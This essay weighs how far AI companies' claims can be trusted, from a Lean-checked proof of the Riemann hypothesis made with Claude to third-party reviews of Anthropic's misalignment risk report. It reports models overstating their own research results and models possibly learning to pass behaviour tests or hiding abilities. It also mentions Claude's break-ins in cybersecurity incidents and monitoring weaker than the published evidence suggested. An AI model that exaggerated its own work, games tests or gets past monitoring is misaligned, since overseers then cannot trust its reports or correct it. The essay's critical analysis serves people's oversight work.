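On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Anthropic had at least as much to gain from this as OpenAI had from the Erdős claim, because it had filed its IPO prospectus with the SEC by late October (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*).

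As with the attack on HAWK, the incentive made no difference. Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for mathematics. The author writes the theorem and every step of the argument in exact notation. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from earlier steps or from the axioms, and rejects the proof if any step doesn't.

A sceptic can check the proof without reading all 17 million lines. They need to read the statement of the theorem, which takes only a few lines, to make sure that it really is the Riemann hypothesis. They also need to read the list of assumptions that Lean prints, to make sure that the author hasn't added an extra one. Anyone with a powerful enough computer can run the check again, using a kernel that somebody else wrote if they don't trust the first one.

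Lean's community certified the proof the next day, according to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The mathematician Michael Rubinstein also confirmed both the proof and a second version of only 76,000 lines with his own computer checks. In October, OpenAI had also published a Lean proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about waves.

Lean would almost never accept a proof of a false theorem, so the speaker's honesty hardly affects the odds that the theorem is true. Someone who thinks Anthropic's executives lie constantly should be as sure of this theorem as someone who admires them. Applying the same distrust to everything AI companies announce would clearly be a mistake here.

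But Lean checks only the theorem, not how much of the work Claude did. Alpöge says he guided the approach until Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", and we still depend on him and on Anthropic's records for that account. The proof also doesn't show that Claude would do well at work whose results a computer can't check.

### When models exaggerate their own results

AI research is one kind of work that is harder to check, and AI companies say they are building systems that will do it without people. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch AI tested whether current models could do this. Epoch AI asked the models to invent a new way of training AI and let them run experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computing. It then compared their best methods with one that human researchers had recently published and the models had not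 seen. In that method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. If the human method raised a score from 40 to 60, for example, Sol's method would have raised it to 43. Two newer models did better, though they didn't fully solve the task and already had information about the human method.

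The models' accounts of their work also overstated what they had achieved, which is why Owen and Bye subtitled their article "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise".

The comparison is demanding because Epoch AI chose a human idea that had worked well enough to publish, and most human ideas don't. It also covers only one task, and Epoch AI calls the results early. Still, they are a reason to be careful with any announcement that relies on a model's description of its own success. Such a description can be exaggerated even though the model has no financial stake in the company. An honest engineer who repeated it would spread the exaggeration, and a listener who discounted only what executives say would miss it.

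High test scores don't guarantee good work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks that Epoch AI's own staff do. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two models that rank highest on its index of AI capabilities. This was one small research organisation judging its own kind of work, so other employers might be easier to satisfy. But an executive who claims that AI can replace office workers should be able to point to a similar trial with better results.

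### How executives' forecasts have turned out

Outsiders can score a forecast after a year or two by comparing it with what happened. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly.

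Some of the misses by everyone else were very large:

| What they predicted | Who predicted it | Forecast | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best score on FrontierMath | Todd | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers | About 2054 | September 2026 |
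| Yearly revenue rate of the largest AI company | The *AI 2027* scenario | $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |

Todd suggests that things company leaders expected in six months tended to take between six and 18. If an executive said in January 2025 that models would have some ability by July, correcting for this would have meant expecting it between July 2025 and July 2026. Assuming that executives exaggerate tenfold would have meant expecting it in January 2030. Allowing for a short delay would have made the executives' forecasts more accurate, but assuming a tenfold exaggeration would have made them much less accurate.

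Sceptics can be overconfident too. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict AI's progress in mathematics. Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy" and was wrong, even though he has less to gain from praising AI than Schmidt does.

Todd's results are a limited guide to whom to trust. He argued in 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and he chose which forecasts to score, including his own. More importantly, anyone who always predicts fast progress will look accurate after 18 months of unusually fast progress. If AI had stalled in 2025, the same executives would have looked wrong, and listeners couldn't have known in advance which would happen.

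The cautious majority's most accurate forecasts were about the economy. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. Altman has admitted that he expected AI to disrupt the software industry sooner than it did. Executives may be better at predicting what their models will be able to do than how quickly everyone else will change, so their warnings about jobs deserve more skepticism than their predictions about test scores.

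### Why a capability test doesn't measure the risk of catastrophe

An AI model needs more than dangerous capabilities to cause a catastrophe. Someone also has to misuse it, or it has to act against its developers' wishes, and both the safeguards and any attempts to limit the damage have to fail.

Suppose a test proves that a model is able to cause a catastrophe. If there is a 2% chance that it will try, a 10% chance that the safeguards then fail and a 20% chance that nobody contains the harm, the risk of catastrophe is 0.02 × 0.10 × 0.20, or 0.04%. If those chances are 20%, 50% and 40%, the risk is 4%, a hundred times higher with the same test result. An executive who infers a high risk of disaster from an impressive test score alone has left out most of the calculation, and so has one who promises safety because a model behaved well in tests.

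In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) explains why outsiders can't easily fill in the missing numbers. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control. Companies report how their models do on tests of good behaviour, but training may simply have taught the models to pass those tests. Cotra also notes that companies don't usually make claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify.

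Anthropic has come closer than most. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, breaks its argument about misalignment into eight numbered claims, including that its models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. The company also lists ways it could be wrong and includes Claude's review of the assessment. Given how Epoch AI's models described their own work, that review probably deserves the least weight of anything in the document.

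Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* points out that the company had called it "very low" in February. A listener who distrusts alarming statements because they might attract investors should be equally wary of Anthropic's conclusion, because a finding of high risk could have forced the company to hold back its best products.

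In October, METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the argument in their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but for a different reason. They mainly credited the models' inability to cause a catastrophe, rather than Anthropic's training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

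Anthropic's conclusion was probably right, but its argument didn't support it. An outsider who read only the company's summary would have reached the same conclusion but trusted the safeguards too much.

METR's reason for reassurance also gets weaker every time a company releases a better model. If limited ability keeps the risk low, a capability test does bear directly on danger here, because it can show when models are no longer so limited. But that change is becoming harder to detect. In June, METR (2026) gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 some of its hardest software tasks and could not find the upper limit of the model's ability. By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warned that the abilities most relevant to AI research were growing quickly and getting harder to measure.

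Outside scrutiny also led Anthropic to a failure it had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says the company found the fourth of Claude's break-ins while gathering material to share with METR. Its first count of three was an honest mistake, because its first search had overlooked the set of records containing the fourth. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

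Anthropic had the right to veto or censor the October review but removed nothing. It later gave METR much more access for a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside that study, agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July. But it said Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

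Readers can check only part of the reasoning behind these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the removed information could help other developers move faster. That makes sense if the technology is as dangerous as the company says, but it would also suit a company protecting its lead. METR could still tell readers that the evidence existed and describe in general terms what was missing, which is more than readers usually learn from an interview with an executive.
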